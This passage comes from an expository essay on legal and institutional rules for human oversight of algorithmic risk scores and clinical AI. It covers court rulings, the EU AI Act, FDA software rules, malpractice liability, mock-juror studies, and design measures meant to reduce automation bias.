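The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to meet. People get high scores largely because of their criminal records, and a criminal record is a standard reason for a longer sentence. A judge who relied entirely on the score could therefore nearly always cite another reason. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction is clear enough in principle, but the record usually doesn't show which of the two a judge did.

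So an appeal court can detect when a judge openly lets the score decide, or gives no other reason, but probably not when a judge defers to it without saying so. Comparing many sentences passed with and without a score, as researchers did in Virginia, can show the score's average influence. But the comparison can't identify which defendants would have got less time without the score, and an appeal court has to decide one defendant's case.

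The *Loomis* rule is still worth having because it makes judges write down reasons that the defendant can challenge, and some judges will notice while writing that they don't have any. But the rule relies on the judge to be cautious about the tool, and the judge is the person in the courtroom least able to test it.

### Ewert and the duty to check the tool

Canada's Supreme Court put that burden on the institution in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in federal custody, objected to five tools the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. One was Static-99, which also greatly overpredicted reoffending in one of the studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed. Ewert complained that nobody had established whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

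A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The court held, seven to two, that this duty covers the results of risk tools and that the service had breached it. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without doing the research to resolve it.

Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about him, or even about Indigenous people in general. This matters because a prisoner, unlike the prison service, can't follow hundreds of released people for years to find out whether a score is calibrated for his group. His constitutional claims failed because they did require such proof. He won only a declaration that the service had broken the law, not a new assessment or an earlier release. Since the ruling rests on a particular statute, a defendant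 in Wisconsin can't simply rely on it.

American health law has a comparable duty, but it applies to doctors as well as institutions. According to the AMA, which opposed the rule, a federal anti-discrimination regulation requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. What counts as reasonable should depend on who has the data, since a hospital can compare error rates across thousands of patients, while one doctor may see a dozen in a year.

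### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law comes closest to addressing whether advice has in effect become a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that legislation authorises, but requires safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human intervene.

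The obvious way around this rule is for one company to calculate a score and another company's employee to sign the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave lenders a score for the probability that a person would repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained the calculation in general terms, but withheld the weights it used as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

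In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the lender's final step counted, because the lender usually can't explain the score and SCHUFA, the agency that calculates it, wouldn't have to.

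The ruling depends on what happens in practice, not on who signs the decision, so it could apply to the county whose judges never depart from a score. It also shifts legal duties to whoever produces the score. It leaves open how much influence a score must have to meet the "strongly" standard. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show strong influence, because the Dane County judge usually agreed with the recommendation but would mostly have done so without seeing it.

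*SCHUFA* wouldn't directly govern a European burglary case, because the GDPR doesn't apply when authorities process personal data for criminal justice. A separate directive covers that processing and similarly restricts solely automated decisions. The GDPR does cover hospitals. If a company sold mortality scores and a hospital stopped treatment for nearly every patient above a certain score, a patient's family could plausibly argue that the company had made an automated decision.

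### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems before they harm anyone. It bans a few uses and classifies others as "high-risk". Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design for human oversight. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed on an amendment that postponed most of these duties, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

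| Kind of system | Treatment | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Banned | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Helps a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case | High-risk | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
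| Medical device that needs outside approval | High-risk | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The ban doesn't apply to a tool that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The medical row covers most software that advises on diagnosis or treatment, because EU device law requires an independent body to approve it. Court software that only does ancillary work, such as removing names from judgments, is not classed as high-risk.

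The Act may not cover the simplest court tools. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their output, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some basic statistical predictors. A points table like the PSA's, which a clerk could add up by hand, might therefore not count as AI, though it can affect a defendant's freedom as much as a neural network can.

Article 14 requires developers to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It also specifically requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital or court using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

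Article 14's requirements are sensible, but they cover the conditions for oversight rather than its results. A hospital could train its doctors, give them a clear override button and comply fully, and the doctors could still follow wrong advice, as the trained physicians in Pakistan seem to have done. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often staff catch planted or known errors, which would be a stricter test.

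### American rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions falls outside that definition if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
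3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on it.

Software that read the woman's brain scan would fail the first condition. A program that compared her chart with published treatment guidelines and showed its sources might meet all four. The same program written for her sister would fail the third, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

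The fourth condition is the most relevant to responsibility. According to the FDA's guidance, the developer should explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how its method works and how well it did in testing. The software should also show the doctor when something is missing from the patient's data. In an emergency, even a full explanation may not be enough, because the doctor has no time to review it.

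The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This removes a reason for developers to add inferior options just to make a list. But a doctor who sees a single answer has less to compare it with.

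The test also depends on whether doctors can check the software's reasoning, not on whether they do. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, images showing the basis of the AI's advice did not significantly protect clinicians from its bias. An explanation can therefore satisfy a regulator without helping doctors recognize bad advice. It may even leave the doctor worse off legally, because if the software escaped regulation on the grounds that a doctor could check its reasoning, a patient's lawyer will ask why this doctor didn't.

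### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice must usually prove that the doctor owed them a duty, that the doctor broke it by falling below the standard of care, that the patient was harmed, and that the breach caused the harm. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. A doctor can meet this standard and still be wrong, so one who continued the woman's treatment because of sedatives in her blood would meet it even if she never woke.

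No general rule makes it negligent to disagree with software or safe to agree with it, but the standard can change as tools become common. An earlier AMA brief raised the possibility of liability for not using AI as well as for using it. An American appeal court decided a similar issue in 1932, after a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm. The company's tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and the court held it responsible even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

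One of those judges, Learned Hand, later gave a formula for such cases. A precaution is required when

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

If a second look at a scan costs $20 of a radiologist's time and prevents a $1 million injury once in 10,000 scans, the expected saving is $100 per scan, so skipping it would be negligent. If it prevents one injury in 100,000 scans, the saving is $10 and the doctor may skip it. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why a tool's reliability ought to matter to the verdict.

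Proving causation is often harder than proving carelessness. Suppose the woman had a 30% chance of surviving with treatment, but her doctors relied on a score that nobody had tested on patients like her and withdrew life support. Under the traditional rule, her family must show that she would more likely than not have survived. They would therefore get nothing, although they would get full compensation if her chance had been 60%. Some American states allow a claim for the lost chance itself, which would give the family roughly 30% of the full amount. Britain's highest court refused to allow such a claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), about a patient whose cancer was diagnosed late.

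Under the traditional rule, a bad forecast that becomes self-fulfilling can help defeat a claim over the death it led to. The hospital's lawyers might show that 94% of similar patients in its records died, without mentioning that most of them died after doctors withdrew treatment.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, points out that when software is too opaque for anyone to reconstruct why it made an error, it is hard to tell whether the doctor who relied on it or the developer who tested it was at fault.

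### What mock jurors do

Courts have decided few cases of this kind, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an early experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give either standard or unusual treatment. They viewed the doctor more favorably for accepting advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give unusual treatment brought no similar benefit.

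In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how people judge a radiologist who misses a diagnosis. The participants, 1,334 American adults according to 2 Minute Medicine, read that a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer that killed the patient. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions of the story and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

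AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
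| AI flagged it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Rejecting a correct AI flag hurt the radiologist's defence in both stories, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer compared with using no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, that alone gave the defence no significant protection. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

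Telling people the error rate made a large difference in the brain bleed story. In the cancer story, the effects were six or seven points, and with roughly 136 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

It isn't obvious that the error rate should have helped the radiologist who rejected the flag. If 50% of flags are wrong, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed. Suppose the radiologist misses one bleed in five and correctly clears 95% of normal scans, and that the radiologist's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. After the radiologist finds nothing, the probability of a bleed is still 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or about 17%. That is a serious risk if the next step is a blood thinner, and a careful juror might well expect a second opinion. Baird and colleagues suggest more simply that hearing about one party's imperfection made participants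 more forgiving of the other's.

These verdicts also have the same selection problem as those of real juries. Out of 100 flags from this software, 50 are false, and a radiologist who dismisses those spares the patients further tests. Those patients will not sue, so only mistaken dismissals reach a court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern that doctors will respond with defensive medicine, ordering extra scans whenever the software disagrees with them.

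The same group found that the radiologist's workflow also affected whether people sided with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 people read about the same missed brain bleed, after which the patient received a clot-dissolving drug. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already on the screen, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read the scan first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

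That is a large effect for a change that left the diagnosis and the injury the same. The study can't show whether people were impressed by the second reading or by the independent first one, because the careful radiologist did both. Bettelheim also asks whether radiologists have time to read scans twice.

The participants in these studies all answered after reading a short scenario. Actual jurors hear expert witnesses on the standard of care, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The studies are therefore better evidence of what doctors and insurers have reason to fear than of how often doctors would lose in court.

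### Dividing liability

Under present law, the doctor bears most of the risk. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than software companies, health systems or regulators, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

Contracts can have the same effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the UK and Ireland, noted that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for this reason. That may be changing. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts across the United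 States are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do.

On 29 October 2026 the AMA, the largest American doctors' organisation, published a framework for dividing liability in which doctors, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the software would each have distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the software's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

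According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the framework also targets indemnification clauses. In such a clause, one party promises to cover the other's legal costs. If a jury awarded a family $1 million and found the developer 60% at fault, a clause in the developer's favour could leave the hospital paying the developer's $600,000 as well as its own share. The developer would then have little financial reason to prevent further errors.

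In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a product would be responsible for its harmful errors. Developers would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

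The case for making the hospital or developer pay is strongest when the doctor can't check the advice. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the doctor may have no way to verify what the software used. If the hospital also made the software compulsory, the doctor chose neither the tool nor its inputs, while the hospital or developer could have prevented the error. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Agyei (2026), discusses a real example, the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at Michigan's university hospital in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. They needed the records of tens of thousands of admissions to find that out, more than any doctor on a ward could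 have examined.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor how AI software performs, because hospitals can't easily see how it works and so struggle to find its flaws. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk, a position that would leave more of the work to others.

A more serious objection is that "as intended" could make the shield either very narrow or very broad. Instructions for diagnostic software commonly tell doctors to confirm the result with their own judgement. If a doctor who skipped that step hasn't used the product as intended, the law would mainly protect careful doctors, who already have a good defence. If the phrase covers anyone who used the right product on the right kind of patient, the law would also protect a doctor who accepted the result without checking it.

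The broad reading also fits badly with the AMA's other positions. In June 2026 the AMA called for "meaningful physician oversight" whenever AI helps with a clinical decision. Doctors who insist on the final judgement can't consistently disclaim all responsibility for it. They can argue that oversight means answering only for what they could reasonably have noticed. That is a good argument, but it supports shared liability rather than immunity.

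The shield also would not help the radiologist in the mock trials, whose software was right, because it protects doctors from liability for the product's errors but not for wrongly overriding it. It would make following the software even safer without making an override less risky, so a cautious doctor would have even more reason to defer. A law meant to support medical judgement should protect a reasonable, documented override at least as well as reasonable reliance on the software.

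Patients could lose too, if the law protects doctors before it makes anyone else clearly liable. In the Alabama case, protecting the doctor from liability could have left the family with nobody to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead gives patients another defendant, the software's developer, without first excusing the doctor. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so an injured patient need show only that the software was defective and caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. When technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it if the patient shows that it is likely, though the developer can still try to disprove it.

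## Working arrangements that keep the decision with the human

A patient or defendant is better off if somebody notices a mistake in time, whoever is held responsible for it. Most rules try to ensure this by requiring a person to approve the software's recommendations. This oversight is effective, and not just a signature, if the person can notice an error, has the time and authority to depart from the advice, and can give reasons for the decision.

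Human review can be oversight in name only even when no software is involved. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review up to 30,000 debt cases a year in which the creditor has asked to win by default. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that court lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 judgments the court had granted and found that it should have refused 4% outright and that 10% awarded too much money.

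The researchers' assistants took 14 minutes per case. Spending ten more minutes on each of 30,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three full-time lawyers. That seems a modest amount of staff time for a real check.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made without any human, some protect officials' discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green's argument against relying on them runs roughly as follows:

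1. These policies let governments use doubtful tools on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People mostly can't do this, because they follow wrong advice and override good advice.
3. So the condition makes the tools look safe without making them safe.
4. It also shifts the blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it.

Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. There is no reason to show a judge a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have passed anyway, yet a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

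Green would require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that their staff can oversee it, and to get public approval before using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly criticizes state leaders for planning how to use AI before deciding whether to use it. Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center, quoted by the Center for Justice Innovation, would keep AI entirely out of decisions to deprive people of liberty.

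The second step is too strong as a general claim. Green mentions an exception, a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of their tool's errors. The Dane County judge also imposed less needless cash bail than following the score alone would have produced. But if oversight works only in some places, that is a reason to demand local evidence, as Green does.

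The third step has less support. In Green's examples, officials cite human oversight to defend their tools, but the examples don't show that they would have given up the tools without it. Defenders of oversight can also say that accuracy isn't its only purpose, since a defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against them. This is a good reply, but only where the judge's reasons actually produced the decision, so it doesn't justify nominal oversight.

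Some working arrangements can improve oversight, though most tests of them use volunteers and invented cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the research as mostly theory or studies using artificial checking tasks.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A judge who sees the AI's score first may never form an independent view. To prevent this, the judge can record a provisional decision before opening the advice, then revise it if there is a reason to. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before relying on AI, including a delay before the advice appeared. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least.

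In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Judging first therefore makes most sense when the software isn't much better than its user. It also leaves a record of whether the AI's score changed the decision, which an appeal court would otherwise lack.

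### Odds, uncertainty and error rates

Software that gives odds without a recommendation leaves the value judgment to the human. Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested the difference in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). They asked 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. The AI advising them was biased against Black and Muslim men. Participants followed the bias when the AI recommended calling the police, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence.

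Another failure is giving every prediction the same weight, which showing the software's confidence is meant to address. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), people who saw the AI's confidence in each prediction relied on it more when it was high. Their decisions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew little that the AI didn't. A doctor who knows about leftover sedatives could make better use of the same confidence figure. Error rates may also matter after the decision, since they affected how mock jurors judged a radiologist.

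### Explanations and links to the source

Explanations of an algorithm's advice have often made people worse at spotting bad advice, although they are meant to help. Green cites studies in which explanations raised trust in wrong recommendations. In one, this happened even though the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, people who could see a model's workings were worse at catching its mistakes.

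Worledge and colleagues think explanations are more useful when they point to evidence that the reader can check. Their assistant for debt cases shows whether a file meets each of seven requirements and highlights the relevant passage or table in the original. In a trial with 66 law students, those using it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement, on average, than those working alone.

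That is a good result, but the study compared the assistant with no assistant at all, so it can't show how much the links contributed. An earlier experiment with 206 law students, which they cite, comes closer to showing this. Highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Links help a reader catch an unsupported claim but not an omission, because a summary that leaves out ten negative drug tests has no link to them.

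### Withholding advice

If wrong advice misleads people, software could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians treating written cases of breathing failure, based on real patients. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. One group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

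| Treatment decisions where the AI was likely to be wrong | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the AI's advice prevented the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken the absence of advice to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the conditions that the AI did mention. Missed treatments rose by only two percentage points among clinicians who had used such software before, but these clinicians also differed from the others in age and training.

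A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. Withholding the whole prediction may be safer than withholding part of it, though this experiment didn't test that.

### Written reasons and second readers

If people have to give reasons only when they override the advice, following it becomes the easy option. The obvious correction is to require a sentence of reasons either way, and "the score was high" shouldn't count. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students on a flight simulator made fewer automation errors if they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. This supports asking for reasons, but the students knew someone would question them, and filling in a box on a form that nobody reads may have much less effect.

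A second reader can catch wrong recommendations that the first misses. If each reader misses 40% of them, together they miss 16% when their errors are independent, but still 40% when the same recommendations mislead both. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in another simulator study that two-person crews resisted automation bias no better than individuals. The second reader should therefore start without seeing the software's advice or the first reader's opinion.

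Second readers are expensive, so it matters which scans they read. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, software sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this cut readings by 44% and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. The radiologists also saw the software's marks, so the higher detection rate didn't come from the allocation alone.

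### Disclosure and monitoring

A man arrested for burglary may know that a missed hearing on his record was somebody else's. Telling him what went into his risk score before the judge decides gives him a chance to correct the error. Green objects that a right to human review after the decision leaves people to seek help once the harm is done. Many would never seek it. In Los Angeles, for example, defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases. Disclosure works better at a hearing with a defence lawyer, or in a meeting with a patient's family, than in a letter.

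Some errors are visible only across many cases, so the institution has to look for them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Suppose software handles 1,000 cases and sends reviewers the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, 30 of which are wrong. If 5% of the other 900 are also wrong, reviewers who catch every error they are sent will still miss 45 of the 75 errors. Checking a random 100 of those 900 would reveal about five of the missed errors and show the institution that the software also makes mistakes in high-confidence cases.

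Such checks can be small. In the Los Angeles audit, three people each reviewed every file, and at 14 minutes per review the total was about 130 hours.

### The Council on Criminal Justice procedure

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) combines many of these measures into a procedure for American police, courts, prisons and community organisations. The council is a non-partisan think tank, and its task force includes judges, police, researchers and formerly incarcerated people. The framework defines "meaningful" oversight as review with access to information, enough time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. Green had complained that none of the policies defined the term.

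Michigan offers a live case to try it on. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that the state planned to start testing a new system for classifying prisoners on 1 December 2026. The framework's five phases would apply roughly like this:

1. **Define the problem.** Michigan's is prison violence. It would have to explain why software should reduce violence better than, say, more staff, and check that it has the people to manage the system.
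2. **Classify the system.** The agency first screens for prohibited uses, such as decisions about liberty without substantial human review. It then rates risk and opportunity as low or substantial. The risk here is substantial, because classification affects prisoners' movement and access to programmes. The state expects predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate, but its announcement doesn't explain the figure. If accuracy is now 60%, this could mean 78%, or 72% if it is errors that fall by 30%. Without better evidence, the opportunity is low and the framework's verdict is "generally avoid".
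3. **Negotiate the contract.** If independent evidence justified going on, the contract should guarantee outside validation, audits and the right to refuse updates or terminate.
4. **Run a pilot.** This lasts at least six months for a substantial-risk system and compares it with current practice. Staff learn about automation bias and record a reason for every override. Prisoners can challenge decisions. The agency then formally decides whether to continue.
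5. **Keep checking.** The agency monitors errors and reassesses the system every year, or sooner after a major change.

In September 2026 the task force added three case studies, which cover software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and prison classification. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, explains that the case studies apply the framework to hypothetical uses and do not rate products.

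The framework's best feature is that it has agencies consider whether to use a tool at all and compare it with other uses of the same money. It does not go as far as Green's proposal, because the head of the agency gives the approval and community representatives only advise. It also has gaps, since staff must explain why they override a tool but not why they agree with it, and nobody has to test whether they catch planted errors. A small county may lack the experts to carry it out, as the task force acknowledges. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice Final Report* (2026) favours sharing the work among federal, state and local bodies.

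### What the measures would cost in the two cases

The times below are rough guesses, not measurements.

| Measure | At the first hearing | Extra time | For the woman in the coma | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Note a provisional order | 1 min | Doctors write separate prognoses | 10 min |
| Odds only | Show arrest rates, not the matrix | None | Show survival rates, not a plan | None |
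| Error rates | State how often the violence flag is wrong | Seconds | Check which patients the developers tested | 5 min |
| Source links | Open the record of the missed hearing | 1 min | Read the test results and any record of her wishes | 40 min |
| Withholding | Hide the violence flag if it predicts poorly | None | Give no prognosis until sedatives clear | Days of waiting |
| Reasons | One sentence, whatever the order | 1 min | One paragraph | 10 min |
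| Second reader | Another judge reviews a jail order | 10 min | An outside neurologist reads the file | 1 hour |
| Disclosure | The man and his lawyer check the score sheet | 5 min | The family hears the prognosis and its limits | 45 min |
| Monitoring | Staff reread 5% of files later | 30 sec on average | The hospital compares prognoses with outcomes | 15 min |

For the woman, every step except the waiting adds about three hours in total, which is little for a decision that can usually wait days. A judge with 40 hearings a day can't do every step. Judging first and giving a reason would take 80 minutes a day. If the judge means to jail eight of the 40, opening the records, disclosure and a second reader for those eight would add about two more hours. If time is short, letting the man check his score sheet should come first, because he is the person most likely to notice a mistake in it.

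### Losing the skill to review

All these measures assume that the reviewer can still do the job without the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

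Socratic assistants are meant to prevent a loss of moral judgment, which IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, also warns of. This loss would be much harder to measure than missed growths.

A simpler safeguard is to withhold advice in some cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment that gave clinicians advice on all but one randomly chosen case to see how they decided unaided. A hospital could withhold advice in one case in ten. If advice raises accuracy by three percentage points, as sound advice did in the 2023 experiment on breathing failure, doctors would make about three fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. But they would keep practising unaided diagnosis, and the hospital would learn whether they were getting worse at it. Where a missed diagnosis could kill, the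 hospital should use simulated cases instead.
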